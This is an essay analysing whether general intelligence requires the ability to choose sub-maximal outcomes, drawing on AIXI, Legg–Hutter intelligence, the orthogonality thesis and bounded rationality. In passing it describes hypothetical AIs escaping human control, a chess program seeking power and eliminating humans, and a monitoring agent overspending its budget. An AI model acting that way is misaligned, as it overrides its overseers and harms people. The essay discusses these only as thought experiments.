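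An agent that takes D when C is available makes a sub-maximal choice, since D ranks below C on its own function, but it accepts no certain loss, because C yields nothing half the time. Defenders can answer that capable agents make many choices. If an agent faces this one a thousand times, D brings it 12,000 paperclips, while C brings it about 15,000, and the chance that C does worse is less than one in a billion. An agent that cares about its total would almost certainly give up about 3,000 paperclips by choosing D each time. That is a good reason for it to prefer C, but the reason depends on the agent's own wish for more paperclips and the number of choices it faces. An agent content with 12,000 has broken no rule whose violation would expose it to a money pump.

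## Does any formal definition of general intelligence settle the question?

The rules of rational choice allow an agent to be content with 12,000 paperclips. But the necessity claim is about intelligence, and a definition of general intelligence might still exclude such an agent or require agents to be like it. A few definitions are precise enough to check.

### A score for intelligence

The best-known formal definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who examined more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They define an agent's intelligence by how well it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turned this definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

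In their set-up, each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so a tester can set it any task by choosing what to reward.

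The formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
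- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for most.

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 bits and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An all-rounder with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. A specialist with expected rewards of 0.1 and 1 scores only about 0.044. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and takes a random action one time in ten.

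### AIXI

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years before. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it chooses as follows:

1. It treats every environment as a hypothesis, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each turn it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to what just happened, and rescales the weights.
3. For each action open to it, it works out the total future reward it can expect, averaged over the hypotheses, if it goes on to plan in the same way.
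4. It takes the action with the highest figure.

The last step rules out sub-maximal choice. AIXI may take an action that brings no immediate reward, such as climbing a playground slide when the reward comes on the way down. It may also try something unfamiliar, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it does so only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward in the long run. If two actions tie, it may take either. But it never takes an action that it expects to be worse than another, and no agent scores higher. On this definition, general intelligence does not require the ability to choose less than the best.

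AIXI can still do badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the man shoots the player. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer. As Genewein and colleagues stress, AIXI's guarantee covers the average over all environments, not each one separately. Whether a choice is sub-maximal depends on what the agent expects, so bad luck of this kind does not make a choice sub-maximal.

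No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. AIXI is therefore a counterexample to a claim about what general intelligence is, but not to a claim about the machines people could build, even though ordinary programs can come as close as you like to its score. Legg and Hutter also derived their measure from AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is unsurprising. The result will not persuade someone who doubts that intelligence consists in collecting reward.

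Another weakness of the measure is that program length depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can matter a great deal. They built a language in which an AIXI agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. The agent follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a tiny amount, and its intelligence by the original measure can be close to the lowest possible. In another specially built language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score.

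So we can use the measure to tell which agents are general only after someone has picked a language. This doesn't support the claim that a general agent must be able to choose less than the best outcome, because whatever language is picked, the AIXI that uses it has the highest score. Even the dogmatic AIXI always does what it expects to be best.

### Almost as good as AIXI

The same measure shows that generality and sub-maximal choice are compatible. Take a small number ε, such as 0.01, and suppose that in every environment an agent π earns at least (1 − ε) of what AIXI earns:

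V(π, μ) ≥ (1 − ε) · V(AIXI, μ).

Multiply both sides by the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which is always positive, and add up over all environments:

Υ(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · Υ(AIXI).

An agent that earns at least 99% of AIXI's reward in every environment is therefore at least 99% as intelligent as AIXI. This condition makes sense because rewards in this set-up are never negative. If AIXI's reward were negative, AIXI itself would not meet the condition, because 99% of a negative number is higher than the number itself.

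An agent of this kind can knowingly choose less than the best outcome. One example is an agent that draws a random number before its first action and, with 99% probability, behaves like AIXI from then on. Otherwise it does all of AIXI's calculations but takes the action with the lowest expected reward. Since its reward can't fall below zero, its expected reward is at least 99% of AIXI's in every environment. Such an agent would be undesirable, but fully specifying one on paper is enough to prove that general intelligence in this sense is compatible with knowingly choosing less than the best outcome.

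The 1% covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the agent faced a hundred successive decisions and each time accepted an option worth 99% of the best one still open, it could end up with 0.99^100 of AIXI's reward, or about 37%. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), equates having the maximum score with maximizing expected reward under the measure's own weights. If only agents with the maximum score counted as general, a general agent could never choose less than the best option by those weights. But Legg and Hutter don't specify a score at which general intelligence begins.

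### Performance and ability

A defender of the necessity claim could object that AIXI might be able to choose less than the best outcome but never does so. The score can't settle this, because it depends only on what an agent does, and an ability the agent never uses adds nothing to it. Legg and Hutter accept this. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine succeeds in a wide range of environments, they do not care how it works inside.

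Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that does everything AIXI does, except that it always picks the action with the lowest expected reward. The twin gets the lowest possible score, below an agent that acts at random, yet it needs just as much skill as AIXI. If we replaced each reward r with 1 − r, the twin, not AIXI, would maximize expected reward.

The twin always chooses the worst action as measured by the tester's rewards. If its own utility function is the reverse of the tester's, it maximizes as strictly as AIXI does.

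AIXI's definition includes its rule for choosing actions, and that rule never selects an action with less than the highest expected reward. Somebody could rewrite the rule, but that is true of any program, including a thermostat's, so being rewritable can't be a mark of general intelligence.

### A standard that AIXI fails

Legg and Hutter define general intelligence by average success across environments. A stricter definition could require an agent to eventually do about as well as possible in any environment. AIXI may not meet that requirement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, then found that a bad choice of starting weights can prevent this. AIXI stops exploring once it expects exploration not to be worthwhile, so it may never discover better actions.

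Leike and Hutter reviewed the proposed standards of this kind and found that most were trivial, impossible to meet or dependent on the reference machine. Only weak asymptotic optimality avoided all three problems. At each moment, there is a gap between the reward the agent can expect and the most that any agent could expect from the same position. The standard requires the average of these gaps over time to shrink to zero in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not meet this standard. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, does meet it, by adding periods of exploration that it calculates will very likely lose a great deal of reward.

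This may be the closest thing to a proof of the necessity claim. Leike and Hutter use "AIXI" for any agent that starts with weights of this kind and always maximizes expected reward. AIXI fails the standard, so an agent with beliefs like AIXI's can meet it only if it sometimes takes an action that it expects to earn less reward than another.

The result depends on a standard that Leike and Hutter themselves doubt. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, because no agent could do better once inside. The standard also requires reckless exploration. In environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, one that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally just by maximizing. BayesExp also hardly settles for enough, since it gives up reward to learn how to get more. If we say that it values knowledge as well as reward, exploring may even be the best choice by its own values.

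### Intelligence as coping with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI assumes unlimited resources, so it is not intelligent by this definition, whatever its score. In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that an intelligent system has finite hardware, cannot fully control what happens around it, and does not decide when a new goal will turn up or how urgent it will be. Most software doesn't work under these conditions. For example, an algorithm that needs three seconds gives its user nothing after two seconds and nothing extra after seven.

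Legg and Hutter called the resource limits in an earlier version of Wang's definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every possible machine has limits, the definition need not mention them, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Wang answers that systems with limited resources differ fundamentally from systems with unlimited ones, and need not become more like them as their resources grow. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in his definition.

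Wang has a point about AIXI, which is a poor guide to how an agent should behave when it has two seconds to think. Accepting his definition rules out AIXI as a counterexample to the necessity claim, but it doesn't prove the claim. An agent that is short of time will often miss the best option, which is different from finding it and turning it down. Under Wang's definition, such an agent could still always take whichever option looks best when time runs out.

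### Agents that can pursue any goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a general agent by its competence at the goals it is given. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with some probability. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

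An agent in this framework is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It counts as general, up to depth n and with failure rate δ, if for every goal of depth n or less

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · (the best probability that any policy could reach).

If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

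Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy contains a model of its world. Write P for the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. For goals deeper than one step, anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. It shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals.

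A door that opens on 30% of pushes illustrates how the proof works. The agent must push it 100 times, aiming for either at most r openings or more than r, and signal its choice by its first action. A competent agent aims for more than r when r is small and switches to at most r once r passes about 30. The point where it switches reveals how likely the door is to open, although an imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late.

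The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and that its probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though for agents that act at random the failure rate must be below one half.

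The definition bears on the necessity claim more directly than the theorem does, because it again permits a general agent to fall short of the maximum without requiring it to. An agent with δ = 0.1 can be general and still give itself less than the best chance of success, while an agent that always gives itself the best chance (δ = 0) is general too.

### Producing less on request

A stronger-looking conclusion follows from a lemma in the appendix to *General agents contain world models*. The derivation is not in the paper and is worked out here:

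1. Take any utility function U that gives each state a number, and let w be the state it ranks lowest.
2. If an agent can get from any state to any other, then by the lemma some policy is certain to reach w eventually.
3. "Eventually reach w" is a goal of depth 1, so a general agent must be competent at it.
4. Given that goal, the agent therefore reaches w with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

This holds for every U. However one ranks the states, a general agent can bring about the one at the bottom.

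If a machine can add paperclips to a tray or remove them, one at a time, and the tray holds up to 30, a general agent asked for nine will very probably deliver nine, even though a function that counts paperclips ranks 30 higher. The argument would fail if the machine could only add paperclips, because it could not get from 30 back to nine, and much of the real world is irreversible in this way.

The derivation proves that the agent can, when asked, produce an outcome that U ranks below the best. It doesn't prove that the agent can choose an outcome that it ranks below the best itself, because U is someone else's ranking and the agent's own may differ. For example, U may rank 30 paperclips above nine, but an agent whose goal is to make exactly nine treats 30 as a failure. When that agent makes nine, it is choosing the outcome it ranks highest.

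Suppose, though, that the machine stores a function that counts paperclips and still obeys the request for nine. It then scores lower on that function than it could, and the definition of a general agent requires this. This establishes a version of the necessity claim, but only because the definition makes obedience part of generality, so a machine with the same skills that would not stop at nine would not count as general. It is also hard to see why a stored function that doesn't affect what the machine does should count as the machine's own.

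### What a theorem would have to say

As people usually put it, the necessity claim is too vague to prove. A theorem would need to look something like this:

*For every agent that is competent in sense C across a class of environments E, there is some situation in E where the agent has a chance of taking one option although another available option has a higher expected utility on the function U.*

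Whether the claim is true depends on how someone fills in C, E and U, and on whose beliefs they use to determine the expected utility.

| Competence and environments | Utility function | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | One fitted to the agent's choices afterwards | No, for any agent |
| Any, if some situation has no best option | One with no maximum in that situation | Trivially |
| A Legg–Hutter score below the maximum | Reward, using the measure's weights | Trivially |
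| A high Legg–Hutter score | Reward, using the agent's own beliefs | No: AIXI |
| Weak asymptotic optimality in all computable environments | Reward, using beliefs like AIXI's | Yes, but the standard is doubtful |
| Success at every requested goal, in finite reversible worlds | A fixed ranking of states | Yes, because the definition requires obedience |
| The same | The chance of achieving the requested goal | No: an agent with δ = 0 |
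| Wide competence in realistic worlds, with limited time and memory | Everything the agent itself cares about | Unproved |

Some situations have no best option. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 1/n if it presses a button on day n, and 0 if it never presses it. Pressing the button a day later is always better, but the agent gets nothing if it waits forever. Whatever it does, it gets less than it could have, however intelligent it is. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes versions of AIXI that maximize utility functions other than reward, and requires these functions to be continuous so that a best policy exists.

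The claim is also trivially true of agents that score below the Legg–Hutter maximum. An agent that scores lower than AIXI must at some point have some probability of taking an action that is worse by the measure's weights. This proves only that the agent can be wrong, since it may have thought the action was the best one available.

The version in the last row is closest to what people seem to mean. A limited literature search found no attempt to prove it, though one may exist.

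Suppose a general agent sometimes picks an option it ranks below another. We could add a final step to its program that compares the options it has evaluated and takes the one it ranks highest. The modified agent can't choose sub-maximally. To prove that a general agent must be able to do so, one would have to show that the extra step always reduces the agent's competence so much that it is no longer general.

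The step does AIXI no harm, because AIXI already works that way. It would ruin BayesExp by the standard of weak asymptotic optimality, by removing the exploration that sacrifices reward. It might also hurt an agent whose rivals can read its program and respond to how it chooses. Legg and Hutter's environments leave out such cases because they respond only to what an agent does, and Genewein and colleagues list AIXI's inability to think of itself as part of its environment among its known shortcomings. Examples like these could show that the step is sometimes harmful, but the necessity claim requires it to be ruinous for every general agent.

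A proof would also have to establish which utility function the agent has, and whether it covers motives such as curiosity, loyalty and a wish to save effort. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent had chosen less than the best outcome or made a trade-off, as the chess player does by losing on purpose.

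## Is the ability to set a goal aside part of general intelligence?

The most direct argument for the necessity claim needs no formal measure of intelligence. It starts from the idea that a general mind can think about anything, including its own goal. Different writers defend different parts of the argument, which runs as follows when put together:

1. A generally intelligent agent can reason about any subject that people can reason about.
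2. People can reason about whether a goal is worth pursuing, so a generally intelligent agent can ask this about its own goal.
3. Some goals, such as turning everything into paperclips, are not worth maximizing, and a good enough reasoner can find this out.
4. An agent that judges its goal not worth maximizing is able to stop maximizing it.
5. An agent that stops maximizing its goal chooses an outcome worth less to it than the best it could get.
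6. A generally intelligent agent must therefore be able to choose less than the best.

The first two premises are hard to dispute if "general" means covering everything that people can think about. Premise 3 assumes that a goal can be mistaken, which many philosophers deny. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which goes from being able to think about a goal to being moved to drop it.

### General and instrumental intelligence

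Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come closest to defending the first four premises, though they are criticizing a different argument. Many people who worry about AI reason that a superintelligent machine is realistic and would be beyond human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that such a machine could therefore wipe us out. Müller and Cannon think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, but more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

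They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's strongest example is a chess computer imagined by Omohundro. Told to play as well as possible, it works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no humans. This requires it to think about things other than chess. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about how its power supply affects its chess would not also ask whether chess matters. The usual account allows a superhuman Go program to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but rules out thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction that seems arbitrary to them.

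They see four things that someone who defends the line could say about intelligent agents:

- They are unable to reflect on their goals.
- They are able to, but would not.
- They would reflect, but never revise their goals as a result.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon answer all four by pointing out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That is true, but it shows only that some general intelligences do this.

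### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) considers the same four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can think about whatever we can. He also agrees that it would act on its revised goals, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

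Häggström disagrees that reflection would lead an agent to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

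Häggström answers the list of forbidden thoughts by separating being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will stop it from believing that it is. In the same way, the Go program can ask whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, the correct answer may be no. If it means more suffering than pleasure in the world, the program may correctly answer yes and carry on regardless, because it doesn't care about suffering. A participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum thread that Müller and Cannon started to discuss their paper, made the same point that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

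The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did so would have been, all along, to maximize paperclips only until it found something worthier. He concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a fixed final goal of this kind is possible, which is part of what he is defending. When a forum reader suggested to Müller and Cannon that people revise only their lesser goals, they replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal in order to judge anything.

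Another reader offered a computable version of AIXI as an example of a superintelligence whose goal does not change. The reply was that AIXI is not an example of an agent that can reason about its goals without changing them, because it cannot reason about its goals. That seems right, since AIXI's formula takes the reward as given and includes no way to reason about it. But the reply defends the claim that general intelligence requires the ability to set a goal aside only if an agent that cannot reason about its own goals is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do.

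### Would a blind spot make an agent less capable?

Michael Simkin's 2023 forum post, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, treats the ability to set a goal aside as part of general intelligence, and drew the reply that this redefines "AGI". Simkin also gives an argument that doesn't depend on definitions. People apply what they learn in one field to others. A designer could stop a machine from doing this wherever it would lead the machine to doubt its goal, but Simkin thinks the blind spot might damage the rest of its thinking. In the comments he predicts that an army of robots with true general intelligence would beat an army of narrower ones, because it would see connections the others missed. A commenter answered that the best possible war-winning AI would presumably not need to question its own goal to win.

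Simkin's own thought experiment supports the commenter's view. He takes every algorithm that could run on finite hardware, puts each in a robot body in a simulated Earth, and picks the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. The candidates include algorithms with every mental skill that people have. If imagination or a grasp of ethics helps to make paperclips, for instance by making it easier to predict and persuade people, the winner can have those skills. The process selects against acting on doubts about paperclips when that would reduce the number made, but not against being able to think about those doubts, so nothing in the set-up makes the winner narrow.

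### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view its standard form and its name, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" along which possible agents can vary freely. With few exceptions, he thinks, an agent could be as clever or as dull as you like and still have whatever final goal you like. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends.

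He adds that the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we like. He also notes that a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is also about intelligence, not rationality. Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom can agree with Parfit that this man is irrational, because the man could still be superb at planning. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever it takes to understand them. This last defence is weaker against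 Müller and Cannon, who could reply that a machine's intelligence is not fully general if it can't understand something that people can.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, separates two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in any environment. On the weak version, they are compatible in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version. Häggström describes them as cases like the threat to the paperclip maximizer, in which an agent rewrites its goal because of what other agents will do. An agent that gives up its goal because doing so best serves that goal is still maximizing when it makes the change.

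Stuart Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

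One of his arguments starts from AIXI, which would pursue any reward but which no computer can run. Suppose that something like AIXI had a goal G and tried to design the most effective agent for G that could exist in our world. If it succeeded, such an agent is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal G this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to work on it would fail too.

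Another argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. An AI with human-level ability and a goal G could be connected to the oracle, query it about each possible action, and take the one that serves G best. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this could work would have to say that only agents with certain goals can get good forecasts.

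Critics object that this proves less than it seems to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong rebuts only an unnecessarily strong opposing claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never free of values. These are reasonable points about which minds are likely to exist. But the claim that general intelligence must include the ability to set a goal aside fails if even one generally intelligent agent without that ability is possible, however unlikely anyone is to build it.

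### Exactly ten paperclips

Bostrom's examples of strange but possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. "Make exactly ten paperclips" is just as simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so it also meets Armstrong's restrictions. If a superintelligence could aim to make as many paperclips as possible, it could also aim to make exactly ten.

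Many AI systems already have limited goals. The computer scientist Louise Dennis points out that in automated planning, a goal is usually a description of a state of the world, which the system either brings about or doesn't. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Dennis says such a goal might amount to "*enough paper clips* rather than *maximise paper clips*".

An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips gets its best outcome by making ten, though, and the orthogonality thesis covers only what an agent wants, not the rule by which it chooses. Armstrong's oracle can be adapted to cover the rule as well. If it is connected to the satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, the satisficer queries it about every available action, ranks the best one highest and may still take another. If the same oracle is connected to a maximizer of expected paperclips, the system cannot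 choose less than the best by its own forecasts.

The system with the satisficer and the system with the maximizer have the same knowledge and foresight. If the satisficing system is generally intelligent, then a generally intelligent agent can choose less than the best outcome. But it is hard to see why the maximizing system would not be generally intelligent too, unless the definition includes a willingness to settle for less. The maximizing system can even get excellent answers to ethical questions from its oracle, though it uses them only to make paperclips.

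### From judging a goal to dropping it

Philosophers have long asked whether an excellent answer about ethics could motivate an agent. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions and cannot create them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies this view to machines, predicting that an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

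The case for Hume's view is that reasoning about what to do has to start from something the agent cares about. Chess and suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose, have almost the same rules, and nobody could learn from those rules which of the two games to try to win. A participant in the Müller and Cannon thread used this example to argue that nobody can learn what to want from the laws of physics either. Anyone trying to convince an agent that paperclips are worthless will appeal to suffering, beauty or some other value. If the agent already cares about that value, paperclips were never its only goal. If it doesn't, it can accept every step of the argument and still have no motivation to change its goal.

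The philosopher Leonard Dung discusses "amoralists", people who understand morality well enough to give others good advice but have no wish to follow it themselves. Some psychopaths may be examples. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence could likewise write the best ethics papers in the world and want only paperclips. Humans do revise their goals, but Dung replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

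Some people say that it would be irrational for an agent to drop its goal, since the agent would then be less likely to achieve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it never breaks the rule. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality is still biased towards preserving one's desires, even when those desires are picked at random. If both papers are right, a perfectly rational agent may drop its goal, but instrumental rationality doesn't require it to be able to.

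Rationalists reply that a goal is not a brute fact about an agent in the way its weight is. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes this case most fully in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He points out that an agent has to understand its goal, and that its understanding changes as it learns. No goal comes with complete instructions for interpreting it. An agent told to make paperclips, for example, might have to decide whether a bent piece of wire counts as one if no paper is left in the universe for it to clip. Someone told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, would have to decide what the instruction could mean now that we know phlogiston doesn't exist.

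Totschnig's more ambitious argument is about whether the goal is valid. On his account, a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and a general intelligence would understand this. It would therefore ask what value making paperclips serves, and if it found none, it would conclude that it had no reason to pursue the goal. Totschnig thinks people do the same when they rethink their lives, and that doing so is a sign of intelligence, not of a badly organized mind.

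Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton adds a reason to expect the same of machines. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. This is the most promising argument for premise 4, because it would make responding to ethical considerations part of an agent's competence. But the necessity claim requires that a superintelligence without morality be impossible to build, and Railton does not claim this.

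Totschnig's arguments also don't show that a generally intelligent agent must be able to choose less than the best outcome. An agent that changes its mind about what counts as a paperclip can still maximize the number of things that count. And if every goal needs a higher value to support it, we can ask what supports that value. Dennis imagines a hierarchy in which an agent drops the goal of making paperclips once there are enough of them to serve humanity, and notes that Totschnig would presumably regard whatever is at the top as the real final goal. An agent that stops making paperclips could still maximize that final goal.

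Häggström thinks rationalists can get from moral knowledge to action only if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which he doubts but does not rule out. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialize in such questions accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral truths. They were more evenly split on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, with 41% leaning towards yes and 45% towards no.

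Dung argues that even if moral judgements necessarily motivate, an intelligent machine could still talk knowledgeably about morality and be unmoved by it. Philosophers who think moral judgements necessarily motivate usually accept that some people are like this, but say that these people are not making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way would not change what it does.

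If the rationalists are right, though, an agent always acts on its judgement of what is worth doing. An agent that comes to rank ecosystems above paperclips will turn to ecosystems. It gets fewer paperclips, but it is doing what it now values most, so premise 5 is false. The same is true if it decides that ten paperclips are enough and its time is better spent on something else. Such an agent could never choose less than what it judged best, so on this view the necessity claim is false.

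If an agent does not always act on its judgement, it can conclude that paperclips are worthless and still go on making them. This choice is sub-maximal by the agent's own judgement. Philosophers call it weakness of will, and people are capable of it. But an agent's ability to think about every subject does not mean that it cannot reliably act on its conclusions, so the argument gives no reason to think that every general agent must have this weakness.

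## Do limits on computation force an agent to settle for less?

Every agent that could exist has limited time, memory and information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as one that knows all its options, foresees what each would lead to and can solve the resulting optimization problem. No person or machine can do this except in very simple settings. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that current AI agents generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures and have to find a course of action that looks adequate.

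A general agent has more options than it can compare, so at some point it must stop comparing and take something good enough. This doesn't establish the necessity claim, that the agent must be able to take less than the best, because an agent can stop early without turning down anything it knows to be better.

### When to stop looking

Suppose an agent wants to buy one item. Each offer it inspects is worth between 0 and 1 to it, with every value equally likely, and each inspection reduces the agent's payoff by c. It can inspect as many offers as it likes.

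Say the best offer so far is worth t. Another inspection helps only if the new offer is worth more than t, which has a probability of 1 − t, and the average improvement is then half of 1 − t. The expected gain is therefore (1 − t)²/2. Looking further is worthwhile as long as this is more than c, and the agent should stop where the two are equal:

(1 − t)² / 2 = c, so t = 1 − √(2c).

The best rule is to accept the first offer above this threshold. If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five passes, so the agent inspects five on average and pays 0.1 for doing so. The offer it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after costs. Stricter and laxer thresholds both do worse:

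| Threshold | Offers inspected, on average | Value accepted, on average | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

Like Simon's house seller, this agent maximizes the value of the offer minus the cost of looking. It accepts an offer worth 0.83 because another inspection would cost 0.02 and improve its offer by only about 0.014 on average. An observer would probably mistake it for a satisficer, because it has a threshold, takes the first offer that passes, and knows that better offers exist.

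### Deciding how to decide

Someone had to know how the offers were distributed and do some algebra to get 0.8. In a harder problem, working out the best stopping rule could use more resources than the rule would save. Foster points out that AI agents constantly choose how much computation, money and human attention to spend on making decisions. For example, an agent that monitors a cloud service may respond to a fault by running so many paid diagnostic tools that it exceeds its budget before anyone notices.

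The obvious answer, counting the resources used in thinking too, leads to a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could pick a sum straight away or first choose a method for working it out. She could also think about how to choose among the many methods, then about how to make that choice, and so on without end.

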